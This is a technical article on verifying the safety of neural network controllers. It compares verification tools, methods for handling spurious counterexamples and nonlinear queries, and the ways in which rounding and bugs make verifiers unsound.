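CLIPPER proved the most properties, but CORA's sets were usually tighter. CORA's final set was the smallest on six of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER's was the smallest on two. CLIPPER represents its sets as boxes, which become loose when the set of states rotates. CORA uses more flexible shapes and was faster than CLIPPER on the car problem and two navigation problems, where the direction of travel changes. But CORA's method scales less well with the number of variables, and it failed on a six-variable attitude-control problem that CLIPPER proved in 3.5 seconds.

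In the earlier comparison in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, CORA could not prove the TORA property and crashed on the car. In the later test, it ran with the settings from its own competition scripts and proved both properties, in 2 and 13 seconds, with the smallest final sets of any tool. The settings were therefore probably the main reason for its poor precision in the earlier test.

Better settings don't always help. Teuber and colleagues tested three similar tools on a part of their cruise-control problem covering 0.009% of the states that N3V had verified. They tried CORA in ten configurations, JuliaReach in four and POLAR in 12, and all three tools returned "unknown".

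Two further experiments with CLIPPER examine what it takes to get a tighter approximation. Both measure tightness by the volume of the computed set, so they don't show how many more properties a tighter method would prove.

CLIPPER normally encloses a term such as v·cos θ as a whole between two linear functions. The alternative is to bound the cosine and the product separately and combine the results. On the car, after 15 time steps without splitting, separate bounding gave a set with less than a third of the volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. In four dimensions, this difference in volume corresponds to sides about 35% longer for CLIPPER's usual method. Akinwande and colleagues chose the faster method.

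The second concerns where to split. Many verifiers divide only the set of starting states. CLIPPER can also divide the states at a later time step, which narrows the ranges where the bounds have become loose. With 96 parts in both cases, splitting at later steps as well reduced the final volume by 27% on the car problem, taking 25% longer, and by 40% on the attitude-control problem, taking 15% longer.

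## Separating spurious counterexamples from real ones

When a verifier finds a solution to a weakened query, it returns a concrete input, such as a distance of 25 and a closing speed of 60. The fastest way to check this counterexample is to run the network on the input and evaluate the original query, including its squared terms.

Suppose a network computes the acceleration a = 5p − 170 from the distance p, for speeds from 40 to 60 and distances from 18 to 30. At a speed of 60 and a distance of 25, it outputs a = −45. After T = 0.1, the gap is 19.2 and the closing speed is 55.5. The chord requires a distance of 27.75 at that speed, which is more than the gap, so this state is a violation under the weakened query. But the car needs only 15.4, which is less than the gap, so the counterexample is spurious.

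The test takes one run of the network and a few multiplications, but rounding can affect the result for points very close to the boundary. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, this changed the problem, and two contradictory answers could both count as correct. From 2026 on, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed reference program. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise tools that returned "safe". The check also catches ordinary bugs. A late error in the code that prepared counterexamples for Agate, a new entrant, made them invalid and contributed to the tool's 955 penalised results.

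### What a spurious point leaves open

At a gap of 19 and a speed of 60, the same network chooses a = −75. The gap shrinks to 13.4 and the speed drops to 52.5, but the car needs 13.8 to stop from that speed. This violation is real because full braking would have left a gap of 13.5 and a speed of 50, from which the car can stop in 12.5.

Both states satisfy the weakened query, and the network computes the same linear function at both. A verifier that tested only the state at distance 25, found it spurious and returned "safe" would be unsound. Excluding that one point and searching again doesn't help much, because the next candidate may be at distance 25.001. A complete method has to deal with infinitely many points at once.

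### Checking a whole region at once

Mosaic, the algorithm by Teuber and colleagues, does this by using the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each piece of its input space. After LINEARIZE has added the linear approximations, Mosaic proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the input space into cases that don't overlap, each described by linear constraints. Each case has a linear query for the network verifier and a separate list of the nonlinear conditions that the verifier ignores.
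2. Run the verifier on the linear query. If it finds a counterexample, record which ReLUs are on and which are off at that input. All inputs with the same pattern form a polytope, on which the network is a single affine map (a linear function plus a constant).
3. Ask an SMT solver whether any point of this polytope satisfies both the linear query and the nonlinear conditions, with the affine map in place of the network. If so, the counterexample is real. If not, discard the whole polytope.
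4. Exclude the polytope from the search and return to step 2 until the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

This version works with any complete verifier for linear queries. The implementation, N3V, uses nnenum, a verifier that can enumerate all the polytopes by itself.

In the example, the solver in step 3 receives the braking query with 5p − 170 substituted for a:

p ≥ v²/200 and 0.975p − 0.1v + 0.85 < (v + 0.5p − 17)²/200

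The solver also receives the limits of the region, 18 ≤ p ≤ 30 and 40 ≤ v ≤ 60. The formula has solutions, including p = 19 and v = 60, so the solver confirms a real violation. If the region instead began at a distance of 20, the formula would have no solution, because the left side of the second atom would exceed the right side by at least 0.3 everywhere. Mosaic would then discard the region with all its spurious points.

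The formula's only variables are p and v, however many neurons the network has. A direct encoding of the network needs additional variables for the neurons, because the solver has to work out their values. Here the on/off pattern is already fixed, so the neurons' values and the output a are known affine functions of the inputs. Describing the polytope may take one inequality per ReLU, but these add no variables. Controllers often have only a few inputs, so the formula has few variables.

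### Why the procedure is sound and complete

Teuber and colleagues prove that, for a piecewise linear network and a polynomial query on a bounded range, Mosaic returns "unsafe" if and only if a real counterexample exists.

Mosaic is sound, meaning it cannot return "safe" when a real counterexample exists. LINEARIZE doesn't change the query's solutions, and the cases from step 1 together cover all of them, so any real counterexample belongs to some case. It also satisfies that case's linear query, because that query only leaves out some of the case's conditions. The enumeration covers every solution of the linear query, so one of the polytopes contains the counterexample. The affine map agrees with the network on that polytope, so the SMT solver finds a solution there.

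To show completeness, suppose Mosaic returns "unsafe". The SMT solver has then found a point that satisfies the linear and nonlinear conditions of some case, and therefore the original query. Its output is the network's real output because the affine map agrees with the network. Mosaic always finishes because there are finitely many cases and on/off patterns, and each problem given to the SMT solver is decidable.

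In the worst case, the running time is still enormous. With M atoms, N ReLUs and I inputs, Teuber and colleagues give it as roughly

2 to the power (M + N + 2ᴵ)

There are up to 2ᴹ combinations of truth values for the atoms and 2ᴺ on/off patterns, and the exact method for polynomials takes doubly exponential time in the number of variables. If its only variables are the I inputs, the worst-case running time is exponential in M + N + 2ᴵ. If it had to handle the neurons too, the exponent would be M + 2ᴺ⁺ᴵ. For the small cruise-control network, with 128 ReLUs and two inputs, these exponents are M + 132 and M + 2¹³⁰. Most on/off patterns never occur in practice, so the actual running time is much shorter than this worst case.

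The theorem doesn't cover sines, and it assumes that the SMT solver has unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues limited each check to four seconds when they analysed a network that steers an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. In 4.1 hours, N3V listed all potentially unsafe regions and confirmed real counterexamples in 72 of them. The network had steered the airship for 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, because the gusts that make it crash are very rare in random wind.

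### The collision-avoidance study

The largest test of Mosaic uses networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which recommend turns. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs and chooses among nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 feet per minute". The previous advisory determines which network is used. The networks are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

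Teuber and colleagues took an existing safety proof for a control envelope and checked whether the networks' advisories stay within it. They considered other aircraft in level flight, relative heights up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. They left out the "clear of conflict" advisory.

The network gives the advisory with the highest score. The query describes this with one atom for each advisory, stating that its score is the highest. This replaces sorting all nine scores, which would have 362,880 possible orders.

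| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
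| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

The proof that depended on the exact check was the one for "do not climb". Without that check, a verifier would have had to return "unknown" for a safe network.

In one real counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb, and the network then advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. A near collision occurs six seconds later, although a different advisory would have prevented it.

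The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how finely the network and the approximation divide the input space, and some regions may be tiny. The two positive results are limited to level flight. An incomplete search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

A full list of unsafe regions can help repair a network. For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues retrained the large network with about 13% of the training runs starting inside its counterexample regions. After two rounds, the only unsafe states left were at very small distances, where an emergency braking system could take over.

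### General solvers on the complete problem

Teuber and colleagues also tested whether general solvers could handle the cruise-control problem without Mosaic. They translated the large network, with its 256 ReLUs, into a formula and gave it to six solvers along with the nonlinear query. They did the same for the retrained network, which N3V proved safe outside the small remaining region. Each solver had 12 hours.

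| Solver | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| dReal | Timeout | Timeout |
| Z3 | Unknown after 510 s | Unknown after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | Unknown after 2,550 s | Unknown after 2,269 s |
| cvc5 | Timeout | Timeout |
| MathSAT | Timeout | Timeout |
| N3V | Unsafe, 87 s | Safe, 124 s |

Z3++ and cvc5 had taken the top two places for nonlinear real arithmetic in the 2023 SMT solver competition, so they were strong solvers to test. Z3 did not solve the full problem, but N3V uses it for exact checks on formulas with two variables, where it works well. This suggests that the network was the main obstacle. However, the tests covered only two closely related networks and one way of encoding them, and newer versions of these solvers may do better.

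### Splitting the range

Many verifiers avoid exact reasoning about polynomials and respond to a spurious counterexample by improving the approximation. The simplest way is to split the range, since linear bounds are tighter on smaller ranges.

In the earlier example region, with distances from 20 to 30, the car's new speed is between 33 and 58. A single chord over this range is 0.5 too high at a speed of 53, more than the margin of 0.3, so the verifier reports a spurious violation. If it splits the range in half, the chords are at most 0.2 too high and the proof succeeds without an SMT solver.

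But splitting may never finish if a controller has no margin. Suppose a network always brakes fully, with a = −100, at speeds of at least 10. The braking query becomes

p ≥ v²/200 and p − 0.1v + 0.5 < (v − 10)²/200

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives v²/200 − 0.1v + 0.5, so the second atom simplifies to p < v²/200. This contradicts the first atom, so an exact solver can prove the network safe immediately. A verifier that bounds the two squares separately always leaves a small gap between the bounds, so it will find spurious counterexamples near the curve p = v²/200 however often it splits the range.

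The same can happen with other invariants if only the strongest permitted action is safe at their boundary.

### Splitting neurons

A spurious counterexample can also result from the linear bounds on the network's neurons. A verifier can then split a ReLU into two cases, one where its input is at most 0 and one where it is at least 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

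For example, the network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has a maximum of 1 for x from −1 to 2, but bounding the two neurons separately gives at best 4/3. Splitting the second neuron divides the inputs at x = 1:

- If x ≤ 1, the second neuron is off and the first has inputs from −1 to 1. Its chord gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 1, both neurons are on and y = 2 − x, which is at most 1.

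One split therefore gives the exact maximum.

Branch and bound repeats this process. It computes a bound for each case, discards the cases in which the bound proves the property, and splits the others again. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls it the state-of-the-art approach because it uses fast approximate verifiers and splits only where a false alarm occurs. Branch and bound is complete for a ReLU network with a linear property, because the whole problem is linear once every uncertain neuron has been split. The number of cases can double with every split, so most research aims to reduce the number of splits.

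Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, reuse information from cases that the verifier has already proved. Suppose it has shown that no counterexample exists when neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Let z₁ and z₃ be 1 if the respective neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The verifier can then add the constraint

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

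to every remaining case. Some inputs do switch both neurons off, but none of them is a counterexample, so excluding them is sound. The constraint can tighten the bounds even in cases where the verifier hasn't split either neuron. The method also tries to remove neurons from the constraint. If neuron 3 being off is enough for the proof, z₃ ≥ 1 excludes many more inputs.

### Branch and bound for other nonlinear functions

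Unlike a ReLU, a sine or a product has no obvious point at which to split, and it is still curved after splitting. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) addresses these problems with GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN.

GenBaB looks for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the linear bounds on the two parts. It computes these points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. This took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per network, but is needed only once.

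GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the bound on the output. Recomputing that bound for every neuron would take too long, so it updates only the functions that directly use the neuron's value, then uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to get from there to the network's inputs in one step.

Shi and colleagues tested this on networks that classify small colour photographs. They removed images that a basic method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the rest for each network. The table shows how many of the 100 images each version verified within 300 seconds, for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. "Simple splitting" always splits in the middle and uses an older rule to choose the neuron.

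| Activation function | No splitting | Simple splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 82 |

Choosing which neuron to split mattered most. For the sine network, the new rule for choosing it raised the number of verified images from 9 to 56, and the precomputed splitting points added another 4. Splitting helped less on larger networks. With 500 sine neurons per layer, GenBaB verified 22 images, compared with 4 without splitting.

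The ml4acopf benchmark for electricity grids is closer to the nonlinear queries discussed here. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 instances that Shi and colleagues used, and GenBaB verified the other 22. It verified 16 without splitting and 18 or 21 when it split only the ReLUs, depending on the rule for choosing them, so splitting the curved functions as well added one to four proofs.

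These results show that branch and bound can settle nonlinear problems in practice, but it is no longer guaranteed to be complete, because after any finite number of splits a sine is still curved and its bounds still leave a gap. GenBaB keeps splitting until it has proved every case or run out of time.

### Splitting in the recent competitions

The VNN-COMP reports confirm that splitting is now standard. PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones, and CORA splits both at the same time. The 2025 report, by Kaulen and colleagues, describes Clip-and-Verify, a new component of α,β-CROWN that can remove the parts of a case it has already proved and tighten the bounds on the rest. Its developers report that this reduced both the problem size and the running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

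The 2026 competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It proved 54 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Three tools that use splitting, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, each proved 139 and found counterexamples for the remaining 47, solving the whole benchmark within a limit of about two minutes per property. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but faster hardware seems unlikely to have closed this gap, since more time does not tighten the bounds without splitting.

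Other problems are still hard, including a new benchmark of 60 instances from image classifiers, chosen partly because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved the most, with 38, and SuperSimple proved none of the properties. N3V did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so the competition gives no direct comparison between branch and bound and Mosaic's exact check.

### Excluding a spurious point with a linear constraint

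Incremental linearization starts with a very rough approximation and adds constraints only where a spurious solution shows they are needed. Teuber and colleagues included MathSAT in their comparison because it uses this method.

For the braking condition, the solver replaces v²/200 with a new variable s. It then solves the resulting linear problem and compares s with the true value of the square. Suppose it finds a solution with v = 60 and s = 17.5. The true value is 18, so s is too low. The solver adds the tangent at 60:

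s ≥ 0.6v − 18

This excludes the spurious solution because it requires s ≥ 18 at that speed. It also holds for every v, so it excludes no real solutions.

If s is too high, for example 30 at the same speed, a tangent doesn't help. The solver needs chords that meet the curve at v = 60, and each is valid only on its own side:

if v ≤ 60, then s ≤ 0.3v
if v ≥ 60, then s ≤ 0.8v − 30

These constraints hold for speeds from 0 to 100, and they add a choice between two cases.

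A product z = xy works in a similar way. If the spurious solution has x = a and y = b, the solver can use the sign of (x − a)(y − b) to bound z. Where x − a and y − b are both nonnegative or both nonpositive, their product is at least 0, so z ≥ bx + ay − ab. Where one is nonnegative and the other is nonpositive, the inequality is reversed. At the spurious solution, both inequalities apply and force z to equal ab.

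The approximation is sound at every stage, so the solver can return "unsatisfiable" as soon as the linear problem has no solution. But each constraint is exact only at certain points, and the refinement may never end. With the network that always brakes fully, separate constraints on the two squares would again leave spurious solutions near the boundary. MathSAT's timeouts on the cruise-control networks probably come from the number of on/off choices in the network, which this method does little to reduce because it refines only the nonlinear terms.

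### Satisfiable up to δ

dReal also refines its approximation, but it stops at a chosen precision δ. As described earlier, its answer "δ-sat" means only that the loosened query has a solution. If the original query has none, the definition permits both "δ-sat" and "unsat". A "δ-sat" is therefore a candidate counterexample, and one still has to evaluate the original query to find out whether it is real.

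The loosened query can have a solution even when the network is safe, as happens with the network that always brakes fully. From a distance of 50 and a speed of 100, the car reaches a distance of 40.5 and a speed of 90, at which it needs exactly 40.5 to stop. The original query requires a distance below 40.5 for a violation, so this state doesn't satisfy it. With δ = 0.001, any distance below 40.501 is enough, so the same state satisfies the loosened query, as it would for any smaller positive δ.

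One could instead ask dReal whether the gap can ever be more than 0.01 too short. With δ = 0.001, the loosened query has no solution for this network, so dReal would have to return "unsat". A shortfall of one centimetre hardly matters for a single decision, but the guarantee without a time limit requires every decision to lead back into the invariant, where the next decision is known to be safe. If the car may end up 0.01 outside the invariant, the proof no longer covers the next decision.

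## How soundness is lost, and what is gained by giving it up

As long as every approximation errs on the permitted side, a verifier can reduce false alarms only by using more computing time, for example on extra segments or further splits. An approximation that may err on either side can remove false alarms without extra computing time, but a "safe" answer based on it is not a proof. Some tools are unsound by design, while others are unsound by accident, because of a range that is too small, a rounding error or a bug.

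### A fitted line in place of a bound

A car with a closing speed of 100 can still stop in time from a distance of 50 or more. Suppose a network brakes fully at distances from 50 to 54 and chooses a = 0 beyond that. Its braking decisions are safe, because even a car that starts braking at 50 ends up at a distance of 40.5 with a speed of 90, and it needs exactly 40.5 to stop from that speed. But if the car doesn't brake at a distance of 55, the gap shrinks to 45 while it still needs 50 to stop. The same violation occurs at every distance between 54 and 60.

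The table compares three linear replacements for the distance required after the decision. The fitted line is v/2 − 6.25, halfway between the chord and the tangent.

| Replacement | Required at speed 90 | Required at speed 100 | False alarms | Real violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chord | 45 | 50 | 50 to 54 | 54 to 60 |
| Two chords that meet at 90 | 40.5 | 50 | None | 54 to 60 |
| Fitted line | 38.75 | 43.75 | None | None |

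The fitted line takes as little computation as the single chord and gives no false alarms, but with it the verifier would report this unsafe network as "safe". The two chords also remove the false alarms and keep the violations, but they add a case to the query.

Soundness can also be lost on a larger scale when a fitted model replaces a system's equations of motion, as in some earlier work that Sidrane and colleagues discuss.

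### Finding bugs and estimating risk

Unsound methods are useful for finding violations, because anyone can check a counterexample regardless of how a tool found it. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found 355 counterexamples in the regular track of the 2026 competition. Sound verifiers use such searches too. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first looks for a counterexample by simulation and starts the analysis that takes more computation only if it finds none.

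Sampling can also estimate risk. If 10,000 states drawn independently at random all pass a test, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. NNV provides this type of guarantee using conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to compute a range that should contain a further random output with a chosen probability. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks than their sound methods.

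The estimate holds only if the states in operation come from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not hold if an attacker chooses them. Even a small failure rate may be too high for a controller that makes many decisions. At ten decisions per second, a rate of 0.03% allows a failure about every five and a half minutes. Sampling can also miss rare failures. The airship network described earlier flew for 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, yet it had real counterexamples.

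The competition's scoring doesn't entirely discourage unsound "safe" answers. Even with the heavy penalty for a wrong answer, guessing raises a tool's score if more than about 94% of the guesses are right. SobolBox received credit for 204 "safe" ("unsatisfiable") answers in 2026 and had only two penalised results. But the organisers usually don't know the true answer, and they penalise a false "safe" only if another tool submits a valid counterexample, so some of the 204 credited answers could still be wrong.

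### Bounds used outside their range

A chord is valid only between its endpoints, so using it in a proof also requires showing that the variable stays between them. For a dynamical system, this is required at every time step.

OVERT takes these ranges from the step-by-step boxes described earlier. The starting states give the first range, and each step's box gives the range for the next step's bounds. If a step's range contains all the true states, the bounds are valid for them, so the next box contains all their successors.

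For example, suppose the closing speed is between 40 and 60 and the network's acceleration is between −100 and 50. After T = 0.1, the speed is between 30 and 65. The chord for the first range is 0.5v − 12, which gives 20.5 at a speed of 65, but the car needs 21.125. OVERT would therefore draw a new chord, 0.475v − 9.75, which is valid up to 65. A single box that is too small can also invalidate the bounds at every later step.

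With Mosaic, the user can write the range's limits into the query, which makes the range part of the property. The proof then covers only violations within those limits, and it is easy to exclude too much. In the braking query, v and v′ are both between 0 and 100. Suppose a network accelerates at a = 100 from a distance of 50 and a speed of 95. The speed rises to 105 and the gap shrinks to 40, but the car needs more than 55 to stop. The query excludes this serious violation because v′ is above 100.

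There are two simple ways to fix this. The bounds can cover speeds up to 110, the highest the car can reach in one step, or a second, linear query can check whether v′ ever exceeds 100.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding errors are most dangerous where a bound touches the function. The tangent to v²/200 at a speed of 38 is 0.38v − 7.22. If a computer kept only two significant digits, it would store this line as 0.38v − 7.2. At a speed of 38, the stored line is at 7.24 and the curve is at 7.22, so the line is no longer a lower bound. It lies above the curve at all speeds between 36 and 40. A verifier that used it to overapproximate the assumption p ≥ v²/200 would wrongly exclude the state with speed 38 and distance 7.23.

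Real computers keep about seven digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, so the errors are much smaller, but they arise in the same way. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that they matter in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that refute the robustness claims of a complete verifier that ignored such errors.

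OVERT's protection is to shift the upper bound up and the lower bound down by a small amount ε, as mentioned earlier. In the two-digit example, a shift of 0.02 would be just enough if the computer could store the shifted line exactly. In one of the sine formulas that Sidrane and colleagues give, the shift is 0.01, so the gap between the bounds can never fall below 0.02, however many segments the bounds have.

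Sidrane and colleagues don't derive how large the shift must be. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so a fixed ε may be too small for large ones. For example, neighbouring single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart.

The solver that computes the boxes is a second source of error. To find the smallest possible distance after a step, it looks for better solutions while raising a limit that no solution can go below. If it stops when the best solution is 9.52 and the limit is 9.49, the true minimum is somewhere between them, so a box that starts at 9.52 might leave out reachable states. OVERT instead uses the limit, called the dual value, which makes the box slightly larger than necessary. However, the dual value is only guaranteed to be a lower limit in exact arithmetic, and the solver computes it with rounding too.

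Very loose bounds can cause numerical problems, which is probably why NNV's sets stopped containing the true states in the pendulum comparison. The sets had grown to about a million units across, and in the final two time steps they collapsed into lines. Another possible explanation is a mistake in the code that Sidrane and colleagues had added to NNV for discrete time steps. Even an enormous set can therefore miss the true states, and a verifier that relied on it could wrongly report that a system is safe.

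### Rounding in the network

Even if a verifier makes no rounding errors of its own, its proof may not hold for the network as it runs in the car. The verifier usually analyses the network in exact real arithmetic, while the car's computer rounds after every operation. If the exact output is −100 but the computer returns −99.999, a car at distance 50 and speed 100 ends up just outside the safe region.

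The order of the operations matters too. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order will compute a result of exactly 1, even if it rounds carefully. That is correct for real numbers, but a deployed network that uses the first order returns 0.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier practically sound if it covers every result the deployed network can produce. They prove that the usual ways of propagating bounds don't guarantee this when the order of operations is unknown or varies from run to run, as it often does on parallel hardware. They suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest result is NP-hard, and they prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order.

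They also tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, MIPVerify and β-CROWN, on digit-recognition networks that they had manipulated to behave differently depending on the computer. With one manipulation, accuracy was 98% at one numerical precision and 0.1% at another, and all eight verifiers missed this. Three other manipulations depended on the order of operations. All eight verifiers detected the easiest of these and missed the hardest. The rules of floating-point arithmetic permit the hardest one, but it never took effect in the eight environments that the researchers tried.

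An attacker built these networks, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. But Szász and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering operations alone produced misclassified inputs. They also offer a solution for networks deployed on a computer with fixed precision and a fixed order of operations, where bound propagation is sound if it follows the same order and accounts for the same rounding rules.

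Another approach is to verify the program that computes the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without separate models of the mathematical library functions, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Only PeSCo wrongly declared properties true, between 10 and 27 times depending on the setting. Most tools gave no answer in most runs, so this approach is still far from replacing the specialised verifiers.

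### Tests with planted counterexamples

A false "safe" verdict is hard to notice if no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No competitor could refute this, and the error in Marabou's use of an external solver emerged only later.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this by planting counterexamples. They train small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to classify everything nearby correctly. They then run strong attacks and keep only the counterexamples that the attacks miss. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The benchmark also contains ordinary properties, so developers can't assume every property is false.

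The table shows how many of the 206 false properties each verifier claimed to have proved within 100 seconds.

| Verifier | Splits neurons | Splits inputs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | 4 |

Marabou's 2023 version returned 29 incorrect results, while its 2024 version and PyRAT returned none. But 19 of the 29 were on vision transformers, which neither Marabou's 2024 version nor PyRAT supports.

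The false claims by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a mistake in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds, and not from rounding. The mistake was in its treatment of average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of values with their average. The code assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that neighbouring windows don't overlap. When they did overlap, it computed wrong bounds without warning. The developers have since corrected this. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

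PyRAT's lack of false claims is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because a verifier that rarely finishes has few opportunities to produce them. On the ordinary properties of networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25% and α,β-CROWN proved 45%.

The competition has since adopted a version of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's 2025 description said every property was false. This weakened the test, because a developer could avoid errors by making the verifier never return "safe" on it. The 2026 description leaves out that statement.

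Across the 2026 regular track, NeuralSAT had 94 penalised results, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Five of the 13 tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had none. These counts include both wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so they don't rank the tools by soundness.

### Interval arithmetic with directed rounding

The standard remedy for rounding errors is to replace each number with an interval, then round every lower end down and every upper end up. The interval always contains the exact result but is slightly too wide. In the two-digit example, a lower bound would become 0.38v − 7.3, which is valid.

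*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, which Tsao and Talbot presented at a workshop in July 2026, describes a verifier of this kind called JET. JET narrows the intervals by calculating forwards from the inputs and backwards from the violated property. If an interval becomes empty, the box contains no counterexample. Otherwise, JET tests the midpoint of the box as a possible counterexample, then splits the box along its widest input. It gives up on boxes narrower than 10⁻⁶ and may then have to return "unknown".

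Tsao and Talbot compared it with four other verifiers on nine instances of SAT ReLU, a benchmark of logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as neural networks. Counterexamples exist only where every input is exactly 0 or 1, so each is an isolated point that even a very small error can exclude. They switched off the attacks that some tools use to find counterexamples and allowed five minutes per instance.

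| Verifier | Correct | False "safe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics card | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics card | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

PyRAT guarantees sound rounding only on a CPU, where it settled a single instance. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time spent repeatedly switching the rounding mode. JET gave no wrong answers but settled only two of the smallest instances. α,β-CROWN answered the whole benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition, where it used different settings and could search for counterexamples.

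Tsao and Talbot attribute the false answers to rounding, which is plausible for this benchmark, but they did not trace the individual errors. They also show that Gurobi's solution to a system of trigonometric equations lies up to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ outside the intervals computed by IBEX, a solver with directed rounding. This shows that Gurobi's solutions are inexact, but not that Gurobi would declare a solvable problem unsolvable, which is the error that makes a verifier unsound.

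### Checking the rules and the answers

Directed rounding doesn't help if the formula for a bound is wrong. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) presents a small programming language for writing such formulas and a way to check their soundness automatically. The programmer states what the bounds mean, for example that L ≤ y ≤ U for each neuron, and gives a rule for each operation. An SMT solver then tries to prove that valid bounds on an operation's inputs always give valid bounds on its output.

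For a ReLU with inputs between l and u, the correct upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l). If a programmer forgets the first "− l" and writes ux/(u − l), the solver could refute this rule with l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where the line gives 0.5 and the ReLU gives 1.

Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network. So the programmer also supplies a statement that should stay true throughout, such as "the current expression is a lower bound on the neuron's value". The solver checks that this statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

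The rules for DeepPoly, a widely used method based on back-substitution, take 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation. Singh and colleagues report that the checks take a few minutes and apply to any network up to a certain size. Since the rules use real numbers, the checks don't cover rounding. They would probably also have missed the pooling error in auto_LiRPA, because a rule for averages can be correct while other code passes it the wrong inputs.

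A simple test can catch some of these errors. ACT, another entrant in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a mistake, but finding none doesn't prove that the bounds are valid.

A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to give, with every "safe" answer, a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Methods for producing such proofs already exist, but Zhou and colleagues note that each works only with a specific verifier.

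Researchers have also begun to prove that verifiers are correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified robustness certifier, published at the verification conference CAV, and work on floating-point soundness for mixed-integer solvers. Such a proof applies to the network in the car only if it also models how the car's computer rounds numbers.
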